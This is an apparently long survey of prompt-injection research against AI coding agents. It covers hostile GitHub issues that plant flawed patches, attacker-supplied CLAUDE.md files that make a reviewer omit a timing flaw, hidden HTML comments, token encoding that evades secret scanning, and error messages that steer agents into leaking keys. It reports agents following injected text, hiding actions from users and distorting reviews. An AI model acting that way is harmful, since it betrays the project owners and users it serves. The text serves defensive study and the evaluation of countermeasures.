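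The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy scores, its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) and the numbers of hostile and harmless items. The calculation assumes that the harmless items were the original bug reports and the working patches for them. It reproduces the paper's catch rates for the scanners, which are 31.6 to 39.6 percent for Semgrep and 10.4 to 13.2 percent for Bandit.

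Nearly all the errors were misses. The judges flagged about one in twenty harmless patches, whereas a coin flip would flag half, so Trad and colleagues undersell them by describing their 55.4 percent accuracy on patches as "slightly better than a 50-50 chance". An alarm from one of these checks was good evidence of a problem, at least in a test set full of attacks. The absence of an alarm was much weaker evidence that a patch was safe, since the judges passed more than half of the flawed patches.

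The false alarm rates are rough estimates, based on only about 100 harmless patches per model. They also matter more in practice than in the experiment, since false alarms easily outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare.

Giving the judges the list of warning signs cut the share of issues they missed from about two thirds to less than half. Denial of service remained the hardest flaw to spot in an issue, because a request for slow code can look like a request for more thorough validation.

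The guided judges missed fewer attacks when they read the issue than when they read the patch, which is surprising because the patch contains the flaw. A judge that sees only the patch cannot compare it with the reporter's request, so an unnecessary helper may look like part of the fix. That may explain some of the difference, although the two tests did not use the same items. Judges that saw both the issue and the patch could make this comparison, which helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best judge. It missed about 30 percent of attacks in this combined check, while GPT-4o missed about 57 percent with the same information.

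Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of how many attacks get past both the tests and the judge. The agents produced a flawed patch that passed the tests for 51.7 percent of the hostile issues. If the best judge misses 30 percent of those patches, about 15 percent of the issues lead to an undetected flawed patch. With an average judge, it is about 22 percent. Human reviewers would therefore still have a substantial number of attacks to find, even with the best automatic check in the study.

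### SWExploit and attacks that need only one try

SWEADV builds on SWExploit, an earlier method that Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested on the 300 bugs of SWE-bench Lite in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*. In SWExploit too, the attacker controls only the text of the issue, but can also observe the patch that the agent writes and revise the issue up to ten times. The flaw is in code that runs only on a special input, so the project's tests never reach it.

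Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent and model, drawn from three agents and five Claude and Gemini models older than those in SWEADV. In their main experiment, they tried to plant a command execution flaw. Depending on the combination, 71 to 91 percent of the patches that passed the tests contained the flaw in code that the program could reach. The often-quoted 91 percent is for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11 percent of the bugs, so that figure is based on about 33 patches. Using prepared inputs, the researchers exploited the flaws in 10 to 73 percent of the correct patches, depending on the combination. They regard this as a lower bound because they could not try every input.

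The paper also shows how filters designed for other kinds of attack fail on hostile issues:

- A perplexity filter measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model, which exposes attacks made of garbled characters. It did worse than random guessing, because a language model had written the hostile issues and they read more smoothly than many real ones.
- A detector of harmful content had an F1 score of zero. A request for a helper function contains no insults or threats.
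- Rephrasing each issue before the agent read it lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, presumably because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still a harmful request.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, did best, with accuracy between 60 and 71 percent on a test set that was half hostile. These scores imply that it caught roughly 60 to 70 percent of the attacks but also flagged between a fifth and two fifths of the harmless items.

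The last result contrasts with the near absence of false alarms in SWEADV. A stricter judge can catch more attacks, but the Gemini judge would have blocked far too much ordinary work for most projects to tolerate.

Peng, Song and colleagues studied an attacker with fewer opportunities. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, allow a single attempt without any feedback from the agent. They append a short suggestion in a developer's tone to an ordinary issue, for instance a recommendation about logging that would expose sensitive data. An honest user could do the same by copying bad advice from a website, and the agent could not tell the difference. They call the result a "functionally correct yet vulnerable" patch, meaning one that fixes the bug and passes all tests but contains a security flaw. (Agents also write some patches like this when nobody is attacking them.)

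The experiments covered three agents, each with four models: Qwen3-Coder, Kimi-K2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All 12 combinations produced such patches. With GPT-5 mini and the agent OpenHands, the attack succeeded in 40.7 percent of cases when the aim was to leak sensitive information. Other flaws were much harder to induce. Averaged over all four types of flaw and the three agents, the success rate was 14.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.7 percent for GPT-5 mini, the two highest averages. The project page also lists "overall" rates of 18.1 to 62.9 percent per combination, which cannot be plain averages of the same results. The lower averages are a better guide to a typical attempt.

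Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to what agents treat as normal. Agents often add log messages while debugging, so a request for more logging seems helpful. Code that runs arbitrary text as a program looks dangerous, and models have learned to avoid it. SWEADV similarly reports that the most ordinary-looking flaws succeed most often.

Adding an instruction to write secure code helped only a little. With Kimi-K2, the rate for information leaks fell from 54.2 to 43.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent without any attack. In another experiment, the researchers made the agent repeat the intermediate steps of a clean run, so its visible behaviour was harmless until it wrote the patch. The attack still succeeded in 47.5 percent of cases. They attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state or, more simply put, the hostile issue was still in the model's context when it wrote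 the final code. A monitor that checks only which files an agent opens and which commands it runs would have detected nothing unusual.

Trad and colleagues also ran SWExploit's attacks on their own three models, and only 18.8 to 26.4 percent succeeded. This could mean that newer models resist attacks that worked on older ones. But SWExploit tunes each issue to a particular agent, and these issues were not tuned to the new models, which weakens the comparison. Trad and colleagues also had to reconstruct the issue text for four of the five flaws because the original text had not been released.

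The judges improved even more on these older attacks. With the guided prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened SWExploit issues with 98.5 percent accuracy, but its accuracy on SWEADV was only 66.0 percent. A company that tested this judge only on the older attacks would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

SWEADV may still overstate how well the judges detect hostile issues. Its issues were revised until a trial agent obeyed them, but never to get them past a judge. An attacker who knows that a project screens its issues would revise them for both purposes.

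*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The original tests had usually relied on a fixed list of known attack texts or a general-purpose search that took no account of the defence.

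Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker learn from each attempt. An automated attacker tries some texts on the defended system, observes the responses, varies the most promising texts and tries again. The researchers used several forms of this search and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They broke most of the 12 defences with success rates above 90 percent, and none proved robust.

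Two of those defences resemble the markers that developers put around untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, had success rates as low as 1 percent, but the adaptive search raised the rate above 95 percent for both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

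Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task in case hostile text has distracted it. This failed because successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step that the task required. The same problem matters for coding agents, because a hostile issue in SWEADV works in much the same way, presenting the flawed helper as part of the fix.

Such defences may still be useful despite these results, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in some cases, access to the inside of the model. They state that they did not study how much effort each defence requires of an attacker. Monitoring for failed attempts would also hinder such attackers, unless they can run the same agent and filter privately. A project that keeps the details of its filter secret has some protection against private testing, though it should not count on the secret lasting.

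*Takedown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents, also concludes that sophisticated attackers could bypass rule-based filters and that model-based checks are not guaranteed to be reliable.

### Trained resistance and the public competition

Developers also train models to resist injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested this resistance in 13 models from 2025. The company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with government institutes and AI developers, and several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were tested. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which limits the scope for favouritism.

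In 15 of the 41 scenarios, the target was a coding agent working in a realistic repository. The participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. Their text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as inserting a backdoor while fixing a bug. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to conceal this action from the user.

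The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was lower for coding agents (2.51 percent) than for agents that operate a computer screen (3.13 percent) or use other tools (4.82 percent). Dziemian and colleagues think the coding scenarios may have resembled the data developers use in safety training.

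A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. At a success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker would need about 140 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. However, participants saw the agent's whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks.

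The competition offers better evidence than the SWExploit rerun that some newer models are more resistant. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the competition and against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks worked 16 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at some disadvantage because the set included attacks developed against it. But the researchers took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so the attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro made up at most about a seventh of the set and cannot explain the whole gap.

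Newer or larger models are not automatically safer. Across all models, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to attacks. The model family and its training seemed to matter more. Meta's SecAlign-70B did not reach the most resistant group, which consisted of Claude, GPT and Grok 4 models, even though it comes from a line of models trained against prompt injection.

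In the replays, attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 replayed attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. A text that gets past a strong agent therefore has a good chance of also misleading a weaker model used as a safeguard to check the agent's work, although the competition tested these models only as agents.

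Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the scenarios still include coding. New rounds are valuable because developers receive the successful attacks on their own models and can train against them, so old attacks are a poor test of a new model.

Only 2.5 percent of the replayed attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but it wrote the planted flaw into a working patch for 85.4 percent of the selected SWEADV issues. The selection explains part of the difference, since those issues had already worked against three other models. The two studies also used different agent software and definitions of success.

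The location of the hostile text most likely explains the rest. In the competition, the agent came across the text while working on something else, and the text called for an action that the user clearly would not want. In SWEADV, the text was in the issue, which the agent has to act on to fix the bug. This would also fit Peng and colleagues' finding that the models best at following instructions were the easiest to mislead with a suggestion in an issue. A direct test, which Dziemian and colleagues leave to future work, would keep the text in the same place and vary how well the harmful action fits the task.

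## Live tests of agents that respond to pull requests and issues

SWEADV leaves out the workflow settings, access tokens and network rules around an agent on GitHub. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) includes them by attacking real workflows. Its framework creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow that runs an agent, and submits a hostile pull request or issue. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any other project. Afterwards, the framework checks GitHub's records for damage, such as an access token in a public comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository they attacked.

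The tests covered eleven attacks on five workflows, with each attack run five times. Two of the workflows used Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other three used OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cline, an open-source agent that ran on OpenAI's models. The attacker could open pull requests and post issues or comments, but had no write access. Ten of the attacks worked against at least one workflow. The other, an issue asking the agent to post its access token, failed against all three workflows it targeted.

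All of this assumes that a stranger's contribution starts the agent without anyone's approval. By default, neither Copilot cloud agent nor its automations work that way, although owners can let automations respond to outsiders. Since August 2026, a comment on an issue or pull request can also start an automation, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026).

Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to Codex and 1,600 that refer to Gemini CLI. Those counts include workflows that outsiders cannot start. GitHub's default trigger also withholds a repository's secrets from pull requests from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the repository. Those secrets include the AI company's key, which a workflow normally needs to call the model. For Gemini, the researchers switched to a trigger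 that supplies the secrets, which Google documents with a security warning. They kept the default for Claude and Codex and do not explain how those workflows got a key for an outsider's pull request. The tests are therefore good evidence of what can happen once an outsider can start the agent, but they reveal little about how many projects allow it.

### Instruction files in unmerged pull requests

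To review a pull request, a workflow first copies the project, with the proposed changes applied, onto the machine that will run the agent. If the pull request adds a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md file, the agent's software finds it in the project folder and loads it as guidance from the owners before the model reads anything else in the pull request. An attacker can therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing their code, even though no owner has merged or looked at the file.

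GitInject's main finding concerns the software around the model more than the model itself. Anthropic's workflow, for instance, instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Once the software has loaded a stranger's file as CLAUDE.md, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owners wrote.

One test shows how little the CLAUDE.md file needs to contain. The pull request added a module to protect a website against forged requests by checking a secret token sent with each request. The module made the known mistake of comparing tokens with an ordinary equality test, which can stop at the first wrong character. An attacker can then work out the token piece by piece by measuring response times. A comment in the code claimed that the comparison was safe against this attack. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file, which said that a separate security team reviews comparisons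 in security code and that the reviewer should not flag them.

Claude followed the rule. Its review said the token comparison was fine and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the CLAUDE.md file, Claude reported the flaw, so it was able to find the mistake and had left it out of the first review because of the file.

The file contained no hidden text, strange characters or suspicious links. Many companies have a separate security team, so a sentence like that could easily appear in a genuine instruction file. If a review agent protects something like the booking calendar, an attacker could write that another team handles membership checks.

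### The same text in two places

Isbarov and colleagues also put the same instructions in the pull request description, keeping the model and workflow the same, which isolated the effect of the instructions' location. One attack tried to make Gemini CLI reveal the key it uses to call Google's models. On each of three Gemini models, this attack failed in all five runs when the instructions were in the description and succeeded in all five when they were in GEMINI.md.

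The table shows how many attacks succeeded for each model. It leaves out the tests on Cline and the one attack on the owner's bill, which is discussed below.

| Model | Text in the pull request or issue | Text in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
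| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in the description, so training against injected instructions seems to have had an effect there. Seven of the nine obeyed both instruction files. For those seven, there are 14 pairs in which the same instruction appeared in a description and in an instruction file. The models obeyed only the instruction file in 10 pairs and obeyed both in the other four.

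Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both files. They could not see who had written the files, so they presumably judged the instructions by their content or reported the flaw regardless. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both files, so the results do not show that newer models have solved the problem. Each model faced only two attacks, and the researchers do not claim to know whether capability, training or the vendor's own prompt explains the difference.

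The wording of the attacks mattered little, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks. All of them worked when placed in CLAUDE.md, but none worked when placed in the description. This supports David C's warning against lists of bad phrases.

The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked against every workflow and model the researchers tried, including a workflow with Opus 4.7. The attacker fills the pull request's description to GitHub's maximum length and asks for a very long answer. The model has no forbidden action to refuse because the attacker is only asking it to do a lot of work. The damage is small, however. Each such pull request cost the owner $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the model declined, so a hundred would cost at most about $111.

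### GitLab and Hugging Face

The researchers then rebuilt two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab, which also hosts code, and on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One attack distorts the review and the other steals an access token. Both succeeded in all five runs on each of the three platforms when they were placed in CLAUDE.md. When they were placed in the description, both failed in every run on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the token theft still succeeded in all five runs, and the attack on the review succeeded in one of five.

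Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the description the same authority as the instruction file, but they did not inspect the agent to check. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the result does not cover GitLab's own AI product. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the problem with instruction files is limited to GitHub. Any system that copies a stranger's changes into a folder and then starts an agent there has the same problem, unless it removes the instruction file or reads the owners' version.

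### Countermeasures and their costs

To test defences, the researchers took the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary reviews that the agent should be able to complete. They ran both sets under each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Do not leave the access token in the project folder | 6 | 5 | Four distorted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the attack on the bill |
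| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Four distorted reviews, the attack on the bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 | Both attacks from the description, the attack on the bill |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything, though the agent can no longer merge |
| The first three defences together | 2 | 4 | One distorted review, the attack on the bill |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Nothing in this set |
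| All of these except the limit on merging | 0 | 3 | Nothing in this set |

The first defence, and the easiest to recommend, is a single setting, `persist-credentials: false`, in GitHub's standard step for copying a project. By default, that step leaves an access token in the project folder for later steps to use. Turning this off stopped three thefts without preventing any of the five reviews. It doesn't protect the Gemini key, which the agent's software holds elsewhere.

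Restricting tools also stops that theft, because the agent can no longer run the commands that would retrieve the key. The lost review needed those commands for a legitimate reason. But the restriction doesn't prevent any of the four distorted reviews. In these attacks the agent only leaves a sentence out of its review, which no tool restriction can stop. A list of allowed tools may therefore make a review agent look much safer than it is, since its main purpose is to notice problems.

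Tool restrictions also cover only what the agent does itself. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes attacks on the agent's prompt from attacks that pass through the agent's answer into a later script. When an attack passes through the answer, the script does the damage, with whatever permissions it has. GitInject focuses on attacks on the prompt.

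Removing Markdown files deletes the attacker's instruction file and all the other documentation, so the agent can no longer review documentation changes. The defence also depends on the file format. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's workflow supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test whether attackers could use these files, but they warn that vendors keep adding such files, so any list of names to block will go out of date.

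They argue that the weakness will last because instruction files are only useful if the agent trusts them. That seems a little too pessimistic, because the agent needs to trust the owners' file, not a version that a stranger has just proposed. A workflow could load the instruction file from the main branch and treat the proposed version as ordinary text to review. This would keep the project's own conventions, but the researchers did not include it in their table, so its effect is unmeasured.

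Accepting only trusted authors stops all nine attacks because they all come from outsiders, whom the filter refuses to serve. The score of four reviews out of five understates how much usefulness many open-source projects would lose. If a project installed the agent mainly to review strangers' pull requests, the filter would remove most of the benefit. It also doesn't protect against an instruction file that an insider has already merged or that an installed package writes.

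Requiring human approval before each run involves a similar choice. Withholding approval stops every attack because the agent never starts, but once a maintainer approves a run, the agent operates under the conditions the researchers tested, unless the maintainer has noticed the instruction file first.

For a project that wants automatic reviews of outside work, combining the first three defences looks like the best tradeoff in the table. Only one attack that distorts reviews still succeeds against this combination. It uses the description, and when tested across models it worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models. With a stronger model, the only attack from this set that would still work is the one that runs up the project's bill. But the set is small, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they studied once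 they let the attacker adapt, so two successful attacks out of nine is probably an underestimate.

### Why simulated tests gave different answers

Live tests are slow, at one to two minutes per run, so most research on prompt injection uses simulators. A simulator intercepts each tool call and returns a prepared answer instead of running the tool. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools. They used 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded in live runs.

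AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed, so its predictions matched the live results in 73.9 percent of cases. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 successful attacks but matched the live results in 79.7 percent of cases, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did.

The simulator misses some attacks because it lacks things that a real machine has. For example, a hostile text may persuade the model to look up the access token that GitHub leaves in the project folder. The simulator has no token there, so the lookup returns nothing and the attack is recorded as a failure, even though the model followed the instruction. The simulator also makes the opposite error, counting an attack as successful when the model tries to send data to an outside server, because it allows connections that the real network rules block.

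The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. The researchers chose six of the ten attack tasks because they relied on things that exist only on a real machine, so AgentDojo's miss rate of 71 percent is weak evidence of how it would do on attacks in general. As the researchers point out, none of the three simulators was designed for GitHub workflows, and someone could add the missing details to one of them. Still, the comparison shows that a simulated test can find no problem because the simulator is incomplete.

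Live testing can also show that outsiders cannot use a proposed attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed one against an agent that repairs failing tests. An error message from a test would ask the agent to move the label of a published release to new, unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five attempts from the owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it checks a piece of information that GitHub does not supply for forks. They dropped the attack from their results, since only people who can already push to the repository could use it.

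### What five runs can establish

On GitHub, each attack gave the same result in all five runs against a given model. For an attack that succeeded in all five, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate starts at 56.6 percent. An attacker who can retry could succeed with a much lower rate.

Five failures are much weaker evidence, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43.4 percent. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded against the most vulnerable model. An attack with that rate would fail five times in a row 64 percent of the time, but an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. At the 0.5 percent rate of the most resistant model, all five attempts would almost always fail. The zeros for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mean that these texts do not work reliably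 on them.

The results may also be out of date. The researchers informed GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, and any of these companies may have changed its product since.

### Comment and Control

Security researchers have also attacked products as shipped and reported the results to the vendors. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026), published on 15 April 2026, describes attacks on three such products, which Guan developed partly with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In each case, text in a pull request or issue led the agent to reveal credentials in a GitHub comment, log or proposed change, so the attacker did not need their own server to receive them.

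The first target was Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt, placed no limits on the agent's tools and gave the agent access to the project's keys. The model's own judgement was almost the only safeguard against a malicious title. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid a bounty of $100. It told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then blocked the one command he had used and added security advice to its documentation. Guan points out that other commands can reach the same data, though SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix.

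The attackers targeted Gemini CLI by adding issue text that imitated a section of trusted content. This overrode Google's safety instructions, which were also only text in the same prompt, and the agent publicly posted its own key. Google paid $1,337. According to SecurityWeek, the company responded by adding more instructions to the prompt and did not change the agent's tools.

GitInject's later attempts to get the same key through the description of a pull request failed on all three Gemini models. Google's new instructions, newer models or differences in the attack texts may explain the failures. The contrast shows that when one text fails on every model tested, another may still succeed.

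Copilot's agent had the most protection. Its attacker posted an innocent-looking issue with further instructions in a hidden HTML comment, and had to wait for a maintainer to assign it. GitHub had three more safeguards behind the model, and the attack got past each of them for a different reason:

- GitHub removed credentials from the environment in which the agent runs its commands, but neighbouring processes on the same machine still held them, and the agent could inspect those processes.
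- Secret scanning looks for tokens in known formats, and the agent had encoded the stolen ones so that they no longer matched.
- The firewall has to allow connections to GitHub, because the agent delivers its work there. The credentials left as part of an ordinary pull request.

The scanner and the firewall both worked as designed, so the attack belongs largely to the residual attack surface, although it also relied on a hidden comment that a filter could have removed.

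GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan sent evidence from the product's own code, GitHub reopened the case and paid $500. GitHub called the exposure of credentials a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further, but did not name a specific change.

None of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE, the public identifier used to track a security flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Automatic checks for vulnerable software look up such entries, so they may miss these flaws. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he knows some users have pinned their projects to a vulnerable version. GitHub's default trigger, Guan notes, keeps secrets away from outsiders'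 pull requests, so the first attack mainly threatens projects that have changed that default.

### Hidden comments and the dates of GitHub's documentation

GitHub's documentation now says that the agent does not receive text in HTML comments, which would stop the hidden part of the Copilot attack. It would be natural to read this as a fix made in response to Guan. The dates do not support that so simply:

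| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By June 2025 | GitHub says that the agent filters hidden characters that the site does not display |
| November 2025 | GitHub says that it attempts to remove text hidden by Unicode characters or HTML tags |
| February 2026 | GitHub receives the report on Copilot |
| March 2026 | GitHub pays the bounty |
| By 1 April 2026 | GitHub's documentation says that the agent does not receive HTML comments |
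| 15 April 2026 | Guan publishes the attack |

The November statement comes from Zhade's (2025) *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*. The February date comes from VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

GitHub had promised to filter hidden text well before someone showed that hidden text got through. The sentence about HTML comments was in GitHub's *Risks and mitigations* two weeks before the public disclosure, but possibly after the private report. GitHub may have repaired the filter in February or March and then described the repair, or it may have written the sentence earlier, about a filter that failed in this case. Its reply to Guan doesn't settle this, because it concerns the exposed credentials and not the hidden comment. Owners can test the filter by putting a harmless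 hidden note in a test issue and seeing whether the agent reacts to it.

Much hidden text is not hostile, so removing it also keeps legitimate messages from reaching agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub that addresses AI systems, classified 1,519 cases as projects coordinating their own agents. In 71 percent of these, agents were leaving notes for other agents, for example to claim a task before another agent started on it. Another 23 percent were instructions to the project's AI from a maintainer or a template.

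A working filter would not have closed the other three gaps. An attacker could still put the whole request in the visible text, disguised as a debugging step, and hope that the maintainer assigns it without much thought. This attack is harder because the maintainer now has a chance to notice the request.

### GitLost

In July 2026 the security firm Noma Security showed that an ordinary-looking issue in a public repository could lead a GitHub Agentic Workflow to publish the contents of a private one. The vulnerability, called GitLost, did not depend on a gap in the handling of hidden text. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that a single issue was enough. The workflow started when someone assigned the issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).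 It could read the organisation's private repositories and post a public reply without approval.

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows to stay secure even if the agent misbehaves, but most of the safeguards did not apply to this attack. The request was in polite English, so the sanitiser had nothing to change. Read-only access prevents the agent from altering code, but the attacker only wanted it to read. The workflow's owner had allowed public comments, so posting one was within the agent's limits. The filter for secrets looks for items such as tokens and keys, which an ordinary private file may not contain.

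The model refused, but Levi, who leads security research at Noma, found that adding a single word to the issue was enough to get past the refusal. The second model, which checks the agent's planned actions, should have had the best chance of noticing private material in a public comment, but text does not necessarily show which repository it came from.

People who reported the finding disagreed about who was at fault. Levi says no change to the code can fix the flaw, and GitHub had not yet documented it when the news came out. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, which puts the responsibility on the owner who gave it access to private repositories. Both descriptions are defensible, since no text filter can reliably recognise the request and an owner can remove the access.

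In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the agent as "a credentialed actor", with access to repositories that the attacker cannot read. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. He had already reported a very similar attack in May 2025, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In that attack, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a public issue to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server.

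Copilot cloud agent can access only the repository in which it is creating a pull request, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*. This prevents the leak described above. An agent with that limit can still leak credentials from its own machine, as Comment and Control showed, but it cannot fetch files from the company's other projects, whatever instructions the issue contains. Owners of Agentic Workflows can set a similar limit unless the agent's job requires it to read private repositories and reply publicly to strangers.

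## Tests of attacks that arrive while the agent builds and runs code

In the attacks on GitHub's workflows, a stranger posted the hostile text before the agent started, so a filter had a chance to examine it. But new text and files keep appearing while a coding agent builds and tests code. A filter that checks the issue at the start cannot check an error message from a test that fails later. Vendors can filter tool output too, but as with issues, a filter that removed every suggestion would also block the work.

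Harm can enter at this stage by three routes:

- Setup code runs by itself when someone installs a package or opens a project. It does its damage whether or not it misleads the model.
- Steering output is text, such as an error message or a server's reply, that leads the model to take a harmful step.
- Leftover changes are files or stored data that one job alters and a later job trusts.

An attacker can combine them. For instance, a package can leave behind an instruction file that then steers the agent.

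### Hostile error messages

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering output. The title stands for Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection, and the boundary is between people who maintain different parts of a system. Suppose the booking calendar fetches data from a server that a partner club runs. When an agent tests the connection, the server may properly report that a date is missing. The server has no authority over the developer's passwords or files, but if its error message lists one of them as required for the test, the agent may treat that as debugging advice too.

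The attacker in the experiment controls such a service and writes its replies. They cannot change the victim's model, prompt, tools, repository or machine, and they cannot make the agent contact the service, which it does because its task requires it. This attacker is in a stronger position than a stranger who posts an issue, and could be a dishonest colleague or someone who has broken into a supplier's server.

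The researchers built the same small to-do application in Python, Go, Java and Rust and asked agents to repair a failing test of the connection between its two halves. When the test failed, the attacker's half returned an error with a plausible explanation and a harmful "repair". The ten repairs included sending out a secret key, installing the attacker's package, deleting the record of the agent's actions and giving the attacker a way to log in. All the secrets were fake. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action, not if it just described the action or printed a command.

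Five models running on the same minimal agent as in SWEADV completed the harmful action in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8 percent). The rate ranged from 86.3 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 99.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and hardly differed between programming languages.

The many runs use only ten attack texts, adapted to four versions of one small application and repeated 15 times per model. They provide ample evidence that these texts work in this setting, but little evidence about large projects. Fu and colleagues expect the attack to work on real projects too, but they don't claim that the rates will be the same.

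### One text in three places

The researchers also delivered identical text in one of three ways: in a debugging guide that the agent read during the task, in a log about the failure, or in the service's direct response to the agent's test. The task included an instruction to look at the guide, log or reply, so the text reached the model every time.

| Location of the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
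|---|---|---|
| Debugging guide | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to the agent's own test | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure comes from 45 runs, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. A model that almost perfectly resists hostile text in documentation can still follow the instructions in nearly every hostile error message, so testing a filter or a model only with hostile documentation can miss this weakness.

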